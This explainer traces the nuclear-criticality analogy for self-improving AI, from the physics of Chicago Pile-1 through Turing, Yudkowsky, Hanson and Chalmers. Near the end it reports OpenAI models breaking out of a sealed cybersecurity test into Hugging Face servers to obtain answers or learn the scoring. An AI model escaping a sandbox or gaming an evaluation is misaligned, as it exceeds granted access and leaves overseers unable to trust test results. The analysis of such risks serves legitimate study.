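# Nuclear criticality as an analogy for self-improving AI

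## What happens in a reactor when the multiplication factor passes one?

Nuclear criticality is the state in which a fission chain reaction just sustains itself, with each generation of neutrons producing another of the same size. Writers on artificial intelligence use it as an analogy for an AI that does AI research. Above some threshold, each improvement the AI made to itself would lead, on average, to more than one other, while below it the total gain would be limited. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI's improvements make it, or its successors, better at finding further improvements. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research.

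Physicists understood how the reactor side of the analogy works by the end of 1942, when Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first pile of uranium and graphite to sustain a chain reaction. People writing about AI still quote figures from that run, a few of which need correcting.

### Fission and the factor k

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. This process, called fission, releases energy and, on average, a little over two new neutrons. Each new neutron can split another uranium-235 nucleus if it reaches one, continuing the chain. Most never do, because more than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Fission neutrons also start out fast, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, so reactor builders embed the uranium in a *moderator*, a light material such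 as graphite whose atoms slow the neutrons through collisions.

Fermi and Leo Szilard's patent *Neutronic Reactor* (1955), filed in 1944, lists four ways a neutron can be lost from the chain reaction: the uranium can capture it without fission, the moderator can capture it, impurities can capture it, or it can leak out through the surface. In the patent's rough estimate for uranium in graphite, about 72 of every 100 fast neutrons survive to enter a lump of uranium as slow neutrons, and those 72 produce 100 new fast ones, so the number of neutrons stays constant from one generation to the next.

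The *multiplication factor*, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, as defined in the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a chapter of an online textbook. A reactor is *subcritical* when k is below one, *critical* when k equals one, and *supercritical* when k is above one. Some writers on AI loosely use "critical" for k above one.

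Adding material raises k because it reduces leakage. A larger pile has less surface for its volume, so a neutron is more likely to meet uranium before it reaches the edge. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, his wartime report on the Chicago pile, Fermi (1952) estimated that its lattice of uranium and graphite would have had a k of about 1.054 if it were infinitely large. The finished pile was about seven metres across and had a k of about 1.0006, because leakage removed nearly all of the excess above one.

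Enlarging a pile cannot make it sustain a chain reaction, however, if its k would be below one even at infinite size. Fermi and Szilard remarked that using all the uranium in the world would not help in such a case. Their example was fine uranium oxide powder mixed evenly through graphite, with an infinite-size k of about 0.785. Gathering the same oxide into lumps raised k to 1.04, because neutrons slowing down in the graphite between lumps then met uranium-238 less often at the energies where it captures them most readily.

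Removing neutron absorbers also raises k, and is much more convenient. Cadmium captures slow neutrons so strongly that pushing any single cadmium strip into the Chicago pile took it below critical. Pulling the strip out left those neutrons available to cause more fissions. An operator can therefore raise or lower k by sliding a rod a few centimetres, without touching the uranium.

### Below one

The uranium in a subcritical pile emits a few neutrons by spontaneous fission, and each starts a chain reaction that eventually dies out. The pile amplifies this steady supply of neutrons by a factor that depends only on k.

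Suppose a source adds S neutrons in every generation. The newest S are present in full. The S from one generation earlier have left kS successors, those from two generations earlier k²S, and so on back, so the total is

N = S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

Call the sum in brackets M. Multiplying M by k gives the same series without its first term, so M − kM = 1, and

M = 1/(1 − k)

This is called *source multiplication*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* (1993), part of a handbook for reactor staff, gives the example of a reactor with k = 0.6 that receives 100 added neutrons each generation. The population rises from 100 to 160, 196 and then 218, in smaller and smaller steps, and approaches 250, which is 100 divided by 0.4 (1 − k).

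| k | Source multiplication, 1/(1 − k) | Generations needed to reach 95 percent of the final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 300 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the neutron level by five. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percent, multiplies the level by ten. So a pile can become much more active while still subcritical, and a large response to a small push doesn't prove that the chain has become self-sustaining. The right-hand column shows that the level also takes longer to settle as k approaches one. Fermi noticed this when the last cadmium strip was just far enough in to hold k below one, and the intensity took "a rather long time" to reach its plateau.

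At k = 1, the neutron population no longer levels off. Each batch of source neutrons fully replaces itself every generation while new batches keep arriving, so the population grows linearly. Without a source, the population in a critical reactor stays at its current level.

### Above one

For k above one the outside source soon ceases to matter, because the chains it started are growing by themselves. If N neutrons become kN after one generation, the gain is (k − 1)N. Let l be the *generation time*, the average time from one neutron to its successors. The population then grows at the rate

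dN/dt = (k − 1)N/l

and the solution is

N(t) = N0·exp((k − 1)t/l)

where N0 is the number at the start. The time to double is l·ln 2/(k − 1), or about 0.69·l/(k − 1).

The formula shows that the population grows if and only if k exceeds one, but how fast it grows also depends on the generation time, l, which can vary enormously between systems with the same k. At k = 1.0006, a population takes about 1,155 generations to double. That would be 48 days if a generation lasted an hour, or about a tenth of a second if it lasted a ten-thousandth of a second.

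When the multiplication factor k is just above one, the neutron intensity grows exponentially but extremely slowly, with no sudden jump, and the growth speeds up as k rises further. In the Chicago pile, with a control strip one centimetre beyond its critical position, the intensity took around four hours to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), a period called the *relaxation time*. When k is below one, the intensity approaches a limit set by k and the neutron source. The equation has no such limit above one, but the intensity in a real pile eventually stops growing because heat, fuel depletion or an operator's rod brings k back down.

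### Delayed neutrons

The prompt neutron lifetime, l, is typically on the order of 10⁻⁴ seconds in reactors that run on slow neutrons and 10⁻⁷ seconds in those that run on fast ones, according to *Key Characteristics of Prompt Neutrons*. With these lifetimes alone, the chain reaction in a reactor with a multiplication factor, k, even slightly above one would grow too fast for any human operator to control. Reactors are controllable because a small share of the neutrons arrive late.

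Almost all fission neutrons are *prompt*, meaning they are emitted at the moment of fission. The rest are *delayed neutrons*, which some of the lighter nuclei produced by fission emit later, when they decay. For uranium-235, delayed neutrons make up 0.65 percent of the total, and the nuclei that emit them have half-lives from fractions of a second to almost a minute, according to the *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* (1993) in the same Department of Energy handbook. *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, a history of the Chicago project in the magazine Invention & Technology, gives a typical delay of around ten seconds.

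So small a share has a large effect because ten seconds is so long beside a prompt generation. Take 1.5 milliseconds for the prompt neutrons, a fair estimate for the Chicago pile. The average over all neutrons is then

0.9935 × 0.0015 s + 0.0065 × 10 s ≈ 0.067 s

Delayed neutrons account for nearly all of that sum. Over 1,155 generations, it gives a doubling time of about 77 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds without the delayed neutrons.

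Source multiplication shows what the neutrons are doing more clearly than an average does. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so the pile is subcritical for prompt neutrons and each chain they form must die out. Every delayed neutron acts as a source neutron, which the pile multiplies by 1/(1 − 0.994), or roughly 170, within a fraction of a second. Those 170 or so neutrons cause fissions whose products release about 1.1 delayed neutrons some ten seconds later. The chain reaction therefore grows by only about a tenth every ten seconds or so.

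Delayed neutrons no longer limit the growth rate once prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction by themselves. This happens when k(1 − 0.0065) = 1, or k ≈ 1.0065, and the pile is then called *prompt critical*. Above that point, the millisecond generation time of the prompt neutrons sets the growth rate. At k = 1.02, the Chicago pile's power would have doubled about thirteen times a second, rising several thousandfold before anyone could have reached for a control rod.

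Growth speeds up even before the reactor reaches prompt criticality. Fermi and Szilard described a reactor moderated with heavy water, in which the operators raised k by letting in more of the liquid. It went critical at a depth of 122.4 centimetres. At 123.1 centimetres the neutron level doubled every 37.6 seconds, and at 124.7 centimetres every 6.52 seconds. The second depth was a little over three times as far past the critical depth as the first, but growth was nearly six times as fast. The wait for delayed neutrons slows growth less as the prompt chains get closer to sustaining themselves.

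A reactor thus has two thresholds, about 0.65 percent apart in k. The neutron level starts to grow without limit at the first, and the growth becomes too fast for people to follow at the second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the gap as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. "Explodes" is imprecise here. Prompt criticality can wreck a reactor with a surge of power, but a nuclear weapon needs a much higher k. Conventional explosives squeeze its core until k is far above one on prompt neutrons alone, perhaps around 2.3.

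### The Chicago run of 2 December 1942

The first pile, later known as Chicago Pile-1, stood in a squash court under the stands of the university's football stadium. Fermi's group stacked 57 layers of graphite bricks, about 385 tons, with some 46 tons of uranium metal and uranium oxide set into them in lumps. The structure passed its critical size at about the 56th layer, but cadmium strips had kept k below one since well before then. The group already knew about the late neutrons. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, quotes measurements of them from a May 1942 report.

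On the day of the experiment, George Weil, a physicist in the group, withdrew the last control rod in steps while Fermi checked the instrument readings with a slide rule. After each step the neutron intensity rose and levelled off, as expected from source multiplication below criticality. In mid-afternoon Fermi called for another twelve inches, and this time the intensity kept rising.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used this run to introduce the idea of returns on an AI's investment in itself. He gave k as 1.0006, with the intensity doubling every two minutes until the shutdown after 28 minutes. Fourteen doublings multiply the intensity by 2¹⁴, or 16,384, which is the source of the 16,000-fold rise in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. The value of k agrees with Fermi's report, but the other figures are less reliable.

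Fermi wrote that with all the cadmium out the intensity rose by approximately "a factor of 2 every minute", and that the relaxation time was about two minutes. These figures roughly agree, since a quantity that grows 2.7-fold in two minutes doubles in about 83 seconds, and they also fit the 77 seconds worked out above. A doubling time of two minutes fits a k of about 1.0004 better than 1.0006. That doubling time may come from a confusion of terms. Smyth's public summary of Fermi's report defined the relaxation time as the time for the intensity to double, so a reader could easily turn one figure into the other. Alternatively, the rod may still have been partly in on 2 December, in which case k was below the pile's maximum that afternoon and the slower doubling was real.

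Accounts also differ on how long the run lasted. In Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, the group watches for 28 minutes before Fermi orders a rod in at 3:53 p.m. The International Atomic Energy Agency explained when it reprinted this narrative that it dates from 1946 and relies largely on the participants' memories. In Invention & Technology, the pile goes critical at 3:42 and shuts down eleven minutes later, also at 3:53. The two versions differ on the start. The longer one counts from 3:25, when the rod moved according to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic Pile*, an earlier printing of the narrative. There is also some doubt about who stopped the reaction, since Fermi credited the automatic safety device, which pulled the safety rods in when the intensity reached its limit.

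The power at that moment was about half a watt, according to Smyth, which allows a rough check on the size of the rise. Fermi's group measured neutron levels by the radioactivity that the neutrons induced in a standard indium foil at the centre of the pile. Half a watt corresponds to about 2.2 million foil counts a minute, using the conversion in Fermi's report. Dividing that count by each possible rise gives the level at which the growth must have begun.

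| Time above critical | Doubling time | Rise | Implied starting level (foil counts a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 2 minutes | 16,384 | about 130 |
| 28 minutes | 1 minute | about 270 million | about 0.01 |
| 11 minutes | 2 minutes | about 45 | about 48,000 |
| 11 minutes | 1 minute | 2,048 | about 1,100 |

The foil had read 119 counts a minute when the pile was 23 layers high, and 12,400 at 54 layers. The second row is impossible, because the uranium's own stray neutrons kept the level thousands of times higher than that. The first row would start the finished pile from the level it had shown at less than half its height. That is very low, even though Fermi used a safety rod to reduce the intensity before the last withdrawal so that he could watch a longer period of growth. The fourth row looks more plausible, but these figures cannot settle the matter. Nobody seems to have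 measured the 16,000-fold rise, so it is best read as an illustration of fourteen doublings.

Yudkowsky's doubling time for a pile running on prompt neutrons alone also needs correcting. He put it at a tenth of a second for k = 1.0006, which implies a generation time of about 0.09 milliseconds, typical of reactors that use ordinary water. Neutrons live longer in graphite because it absorbs so few of them. Fermi's group measured the absorption cross-section of their graphite, the effective target area of each carbon nucleus, at about 0.005 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. At the density of their bricks, a slow neutron moving at 2,200 metres a second would travel through graphite without uranium for about 11 milliseconds before a carbon nucleus or an impurity captured it. In the pile, uranium absorbed about 87 percent of the slow neutrons and graphite absorbed the other 13 percent, which shortens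 the time before capture to 13 percent of 11 milliseconds, or about 1.5 milliseconds. The doubling time on prompt neutrons alone is then 1.7 seconds, about 17 times Yudkowsky's figure.

His point still holds after the correction. Doubling every 1.7 seconds, the pile would have multiplied its output about 26 billion times in the first minute, but because of the delayed neutrons its output only roughly doubled in that time.

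Ten days later the group raised the same pile to about 200 watts and ran it at high intensity for about 45 minutes. To hold a chosen level, the operators let the intensity climb with the rod out, then slid the rod back to the critical position and occasionally adjusted it by a centimetre or two. With the pile critical, k was one at 200 watts, just as it would have been at half a watt. Fermi went no higher because the building had almost no shielding and radiation was reaching the street.

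## Who compared thinking machines to a chain reaction, and what did they mean?

Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles in 1950, eight years after the Chicago run. He likened neutrons to ideas passing through a mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, took up the comparison in 2006 and has returned to it several times since, but he likens neutrons to improvements that an AI makes to itself. People have drawn different conclusions from the comparison: that the process has a threshold, that growth past the threshold is fast, that small changes matter a great deal near it, and that builders must understand such a process before they start one. There could be a threshold even if all the other claims were false.

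### Turing's supercritical minds

Alan Turing made the comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering an objection that Ada Lovelace had raised in the 1840s. Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing wrote that, if she was right, an idea put into a machine would produce some response and then fade, like the vibration of a struck piano string or the disturbance caused by a neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size. In a large enough pile, however, the disturbance would very likely keep growing until it destroyed the pile.

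Turing thought human minds differed in a similar way. He called most of them "subcritical", because an idea put to them led, on average, to less than one idea in reply. A small proportion were supercritical, where an idea might grow into a whole theory, with secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. To him, animal minds seemed very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

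Turing gave no numbers, but the formula for source multiplication can be used to work out an example. If each idea leads on average to 0.9 others, a single idea leads to ten in total, counting itself. So even a subcritical machine could produce nine ideas that nobody had given it. Lovelace could still reply that all nine followed from the machine's instructions. Counting them wouldn't refute her, because Turing had replaced her question about where a machine's ideas come from with one about how many it has.

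Nor does an average above one guarantee that a particular idea leads anywhere. Suppose each idea has a 60 percent chance of leading to two others and a 40 percent chance of leading to none. The average is 1.2, so the mind is supercritical. Let q be the chance that a chain starting from one idea eventually dies out. It dies out if the first idea leads to nothing, or if it leads to two ideas and both of their chains die out, so

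q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The applicable solution is q = 2/3, so two out of three ideas put to this mind would die out. Nobody could therefore classify the mind by watching its response to a single idea.

In Turing's simile, ideas multiply but the mind that has them doesn't change. Elsewhere in the paper, he disputed the claim that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs, and might modify them after observing the results of its own behaviour. He expected this in the near future, but he didn't connect it with the atomic pile. In his plan for building an intelligent machine, a programmer would write something like a child's mind, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try a better version. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better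 machines itself.

Turing also treated supercriticality as an admirable quality, found in the few people who produce theories, and gave no warning about machines that had it. He did not claim to have proved anything, and he called both this passage and a second analogy, about the layers of an onion, "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Yudkowsky's jump in intelligence

Yudkowsky (2006) warned that an AI able to improve itself might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching a "threshold of criticality". The warning appeared in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that he drafted in 2006 and Oxford University Press published in 2008. Sceptics doubted such a jump because AI research had moved so slowly, and he answered them with two episodes from the history of physics.

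In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists then needed hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei. Nine years later, Fermi's pile was splitting nuclei at a rate that doubled every minute or two while the physicists watched. Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first was that the speed of research on a process is a poor guide to the speed of the process itself. Building the pile took years, but once it worked, the reaction ran on the time scale of neutrons. The second was that one self-improvement leading on average to 1.0006 more is very different from one leading to 0.9994 more. The pile's behaviour changed abruptly even though the physicists had added material slowly and steadily.

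The Rutherford story supports less than it seems to. Yudkowsky described physicists in 1933 as fissioning nuclei, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford's contemporaries were breaking up light nuclei with particles from accelerators. Those reactions produced no particles that could continue the process, so the multiplication factor was zero and the physicists were not gradually approaching a threshold. The discovery of a different reaction proved Rutherford wrong. If the story carries over to AI, it supports the claim that experts can be wrong about a technology when someone finds a new method, rather than the claim that steady progress can cross a threshold.

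Yudkowsky acknowledged in the chapter that he had no precise theory to calculate from. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, but he also gave a reason to prepare for one that didn't depend on that estimate. The future might depend on the design of whichever AI first reached some key threshold, such as criticality of self-improvement. In that case, a plan that assumed slow growth would fail catastrophically, while a plan that assumed a jump would do little harm if growth turned out to be slow. This argument holds only if a jump is plausible and the preparations are useful either way, as Yudkowsky believed they would be.

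Yudkowsky told the Fermi story again in 2008, in an online exchange with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their slang for an AI's sudden rise in capability. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes three ways steady effort can produce sudden change. In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible, as farming led to writing. In a cycle, the output of a repeatable process becomes its input. An insight is a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a range of problems easier to solve.

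Yudkowsky used the pile as an example of a cycle, which can change behavior abruptly even though it repeats the same step. He pointed out that if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, he would have put students in Chicago in danger. Yudkowsky called the analogy with AI "inexact" and left the reader to work it out, but he did note that discoveries, unlike neutrons, are not interchangeable. A programmer can't repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code, so an AI's progress would be less regular than a pile's. He suggested ignoring the differences between improvements and asking how many further improvements each one triggered on average.

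A commenter named Tyrrell objected that Hanson didn't need to dispute any of this. Fermi had made a precise prediction from a powerful model he trusted, and Hanson also claimed to be predicting from well-established theory, so Hanson could just as well be the Fermi of the story. Another commenter replied that Fermi had specified a mechanism and confirmed its predictions by experiment, whereas Hanson was roughly extrapolating from a few historical events. But Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either, this commenter added, so the story could make a takeoff plausible, and Hanson had already granted it some plausibility. This seems a fair assessment of the 2008 version.

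### Threshold, speed and sensitivity

The chain reaction in the Chicago pile had a threshold, grew quickly past it, and responded strongly to small changes near it. These properties have separate causes, and an AI might share one without the others.

The chain reaction was fast because its generation time was short. *Why AI may not foom*, a reply to the 2008 story on the forum LessWrong, objects that the pile reveals little about how long an AI would take to improve itself. The objection is sound, because k does not measure how long an AI takes to turn one improvement into the next.

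How soon a small difference in k shows also depends on the generation time. Take two piles, one with k = 0.9994 and one with k = 1.0006, start both with no neutrons, and give each the same source of S neutrons per generation. After n generations they contain

S(1 − 0.9994ⁿ)/0.0006 and S(1.0006ⁿ − 1)/0.0006

Since 0.9994 is almost exactly 1/1.0006, the second number is 1.0006ⁿ times the first. The ratio reaches two after about 1,155 generations, or 77 seconds in the Chicago pile with its delayed neutrons. After 13 minutes it is about a thousand. The difference Yudkowsky stressed is real, but an observer would have had trouble telling the piles apart for the first minute. If each generation of AI improvements took a month, a twofold difference would take 96 years to appear with the same two values of k.

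Writers on AI also use "critical threshold" for a point where capability jumps without any multiplication. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage that distinguishes recursive self-improvement from a threshold within general intelligence itself. According to the passage, humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, yet humans are far more capable, which "lightly suggests" that a machine could become much more powerful once the last necessary part is in place. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, also discusses this possibility. Humanity may have crossed its threshold when each of many abilities became good enough for the whole to work, and an AI might make a similar jump when it gains long-term memory, for example.

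Adding the last missing gear to a machine and starting a chain reaction can both produce a sudden change after slow progress. The machine starts working at some level and may stay there, but a chain reaction keeps growing if each fission causes more than one other on average. Evidence from human evolution is therefore much more relevant to the first idea than to the second.

### The 2013 disclaimer

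Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile as an illustration in his 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and wrote, "No argument by analogy is intended." The illustration makes the idea easier to grasp, but it isn't evidence that AI research has a k above one.

In that paper Yudkowsky largely kept to the distinction, using the pile to explain his argument rather than as evidence for it. *New report*, his announcement of the paper, outlines evidence that doesn't depend on the pile. One topic is how much additional ability human ancestors gained as natural selection for intelligence continued. Another is how the difficulty of improving a mind might differ between evolution, human engineers and an AI. The outline also lists the minimal conditions for starting a rapid rise as a "great open uncertainty".

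### Understanding the pile

Yudkowsky and Soares retold the Chicago run for a different purpose in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), which emphasises how unsafe the experiment was by today's standards. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had ordered a separate building for it outside Chicago, but construction fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist who hosted the project at the university, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. High-school dropouts awaiting the draft stacked the bricks. James Conant, the chair of the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly turned white when he learned of all this.

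Yudkowsky and Soares say the pile did no harm because Fermi understood it. He knew about delayed neutrons and that the process was exponential, and he announced in advance which movement of the rod would make the intensity climb without levelling off. They contrast this with "safety theater". If nobody had known what the bricks were doing, inspectors and handbooks would have helped little. They think AI researchers are in that position, very far from being able to model an AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a pile.

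Yudkowsky had already raised this concern in his 2006 chapter, which opens with a warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He also compared some early AI researchers to alchemists who expected good results without knowing a mechanism. In that chapter he used the nuclear pile mainly to argue about the speed of AI self-improvement, but by 2025 he was using it as an example of real understanding.

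The contrast between understanding and safety measures is somewhat overdrawn, because Fermi's group had safety devices too. Yudkowsky himself recounted in 2008 that an automatic rod crashed into the pile on the morning of 2 December and shut it down while k was still below one. The group needed its theory to know which devices to build, and those devices guarded against errors in the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Fermi could have been wrong. They cite Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that released three times the expected energy because its designers did not know that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would react. They write that if some unknown effect had raised the Chicago pile's k to 1.02 as the intensity rose, part of the city might still be closed to people.

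The supplement also contains a dialogue set in a world without Fermi, between two characters whose names come from Galileo. Salviati sees that the bricks become more active when people bring them together. He infers that the process is self-reinforcing, and warns that such processes tend to explode if pushed far enough. Simplicio answers that every real process runs into a limit, and that scientists can't even agree where the dangerous point lies. Salviati replies that a limit may be very high, and that bullets kill even though their speed has a limit. He thinks the scientists' disagreement is a reason to worry more, because it means they don't know what they are doing.

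Salviati's point about limits is correct, and it applies to AI even without the uranium analogy. His inference that a threshold exists is weaker. Fermi and Szilard's mixture of fine oxide powder and graphite, with its k of 0.785 at infinite size, would also become more active as people added material. But its neutron level could never exceed about 4.7 times the number of neutrons the source supplied in each generation. An observer who knew only what Salviati knew would predict an explosion that could not happen. Someone would have to estimate k for AI research to find out which kind of pile it resembles.

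Salviati could answer that people should stop stacking until somebody has done so, since a mistaken explosion would be far worse than a delay. That may be good advice, but it depends on how likely a threshold is, and the brick example doesn't show how likely one is for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares go further here than the 2013 disclaimer would allow, because Salviati mentions artificial superintelligence in the middle of an argument about bricks and they plainly expect readers to apply his warnings to AI. The supplement's point about understanding depends less on the analogy, since it is a general rule about dangerous processes, including the pile.

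### A different critical point in 2026

By July 2026 people in the technology industry were arguing about whether AI had already passed a critical point. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, they had long used the term for the point at which a model no longer needs people to train a stronger successor, which then builds a stronger one still. Early that month OpenAI had demonstrated a large model carrying out the later stages of a smaller model's training on its own, and some wondered whether this was the moment. A large model training a smaller one does not meet that definition, because the successor has to be stronger than the model that trains it.

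Tang thought a different event had changed the meaning of the term. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. Tang wrote that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Tang thought the critical point AI had actually crossed now concerned whether it would still follow the rules of the exams people set for it, rather than whether it could train its successors.

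Tang's version of the analogy doesn't involve multiplication. A model could break the rules of a test even if k were far below one, and a model that obeyed every rule could still train ever stronger successors. Tang's critical point is still relevant to whether people understand what they are building, because they learn what a model can do largely by testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares want the science worked out before anyone goes further, whereas Tang put her trust in a plural society whose members check one another's work. She proposed testing more than one model, with more than one person monitoring the tests.

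## What would multiply in a self-improving AI, and is one the dividing line?

In the usual version of the analogy, improvements to AI stand in for neutrons, and k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. Human researchers are the outside source, since they add improvements whether or not the AI finds any. Undiscovered ideas and the computers for testing them stand in for the pile's uranium and graphite. If k were 0.5, source multiplication would turn every ten improvements that people made into twenty in total. AI would double the output of research, but progress would die away soon after the people stopped.

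Improvements to an AI are harder to count than neutrons in a reactor because they are not interchangeable and have no natural size, so the position of the dividing line depends on how one measures them.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described k as the "return on investment" for neutrons. He then sorted opinions about AI by the return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in itself.

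His first case, with k below one, is the "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that on most interesting problems in computer science, each equal step in performance requires exponentially more computing work. An AI that puts in w units of work therefore gains log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 10 and natural logarithms, the first gain is 2.303, and reinvesting raises it to 2.510, 2.527 and 2.528, where it settles. After the first round, each addition is about 8 percent of the one before, so k is about 0.08. Reinvestment adds only a tenth to the original gain.

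These numbers assume that one unit of performance does one unit of work. If it did twenty, reinvestment would roughly double the gain measured in work, raising it from 46 to 81, then 90, then 92, and finally to about 93. Logarithmic returns always fizzle eventually, because each extra unit of work adds less than the last, but the logarithm alone doesn't determine how much an AI gains before that. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this case, engineers build AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that the easy discoveries are gone and that people are cheaper to employ.

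In the second case, the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. The world economy is full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. If AIs simply join these agents, growth speeds up gradually as AI labour becomes cheaper and more common. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

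The third case is the "intelligence explosion", where k is far above one even counting only "prompt" improvements. Yudkowsky argued that gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He called an AI "prompt critical" if it could quickly use its gains to improve itself further, by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

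Steady growth in the world economy is weaker evidence for the second case than it looks. It can't show that k is close to one, because a large k with a long generation time would produce the same curve. Growth would be faster than exponential only if k rose as the AI improved or the generation time shrank. Yudkowsky's second and third cases differ in both k and generation time, and he acknowledged that his three cases combine several independent quantities into one scale.

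### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Yudkowsky introduced the pile to illustrate what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis". Under this thesis, for some class of AI systems, raising a system's intelligence by an amount δ also raises the intelligence of the systems it can design by δ.

Let f(x) be the intelligence of the best successor that an AI of intelligence x can design. The slope of f corresponds to k, and under the thesis Chalmers proposed, it is exactly one. Suppose that people build an AI whose successor is δ more intelligent than it is. If the slope is one, the successor's own successor is δ better again, and intelligence rises by δ every generation. If the slope is 0.9, the gains are δ, 0.9δ, 0.81δ and so on, which add up to 10δ, as in source multiplication at k = 0.9.

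The thesis alone doesn't guarantee progress. An AI that always designed a successor five points less intelligent than itself would satisfy it, since f(x) = x − 5 also has a slope of one. An explosion also requires that some AI can design a system better than itself.

A more serious difficulty is that k depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose each AI designs a successor that scores 10 percent higher. The gains then grow by 10 percent each generation, so k is 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the same AIs improve by an equal amount each generation, so k is one. Nobody knows the right scale for intelligence, so k has no definite value until somebody chooses what to measure. Most later models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given computer.

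### A factor that changes with capability

A commenter on LessWrong raised a different objection to the pile. A pile has two variables, the amount of fissile material and the number of neutrons. The material determines k, while the neutrons multiply, and their number at any moment doesn't affect whether the reaction will run away. In the simplest models of self-improvement, the only variable is intelligence, which both grows and determines how well the AI can increase it further. The commenter thought fire was a better comparison, because it needs enough heat to sustain itself.

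A subcritical pile and a fire respond differently to an outside push. Adding neutrons to the pile leaves k unchanged, so even ten times as many will die away. Damp wood may put out a match but burn once a larger flame has heated it. If AI research resembles a subcritical pile, extra human effort produces extra progress only while the effort lasts. If it resembles a fire, a large enough effort could carry an AI past a level of capability beyond which it would keep improving on its own.

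The objection is sound, but the analogy can meet it if every fission also adds a little uranium to the pile. Improving an AI has a similar effect, because a better AI is a better researcher. But nobody can discover the same idea twice, and if the easy ideas go first, each improvement also makes the next one harder, which is like removing uranium. Whether k rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. Yudkowsky added that an AI could also respond to obstacles. Unlike uranium bricks, which do not try to push out a cadmium rod, an AI pursuing a goal might look for an easier way around whatever was slowing it down.

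### One AI, one company or the whole economy

No lump of uranium in Fermi's pile could have sustained a chain reaction alone, because most of its neutrons escaped into the graphite and then into other lumps. So k was a property of the whole pile. A company that develops AI might be like one of those lumps. Suppose each improvement it makes leads to 0.3 further improvements inside the company and 0.8 at other companies that copy or buy the result. If all companies are alike, each has a k of 0.3 by itself, but the industry has a k of 1.1.

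In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that innovation normally involves tools helping to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, and that a favourable set of tools can improve together very quickly for a while. He thought that these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the world's rate of growth. He then imagined UberTool, a company that keeps its improvements to itself, uses them to make better tools, and emerges only when it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

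Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By Hanson's account nobody had come closer to an UberTool plan, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why one AI or a small group of them should do better.

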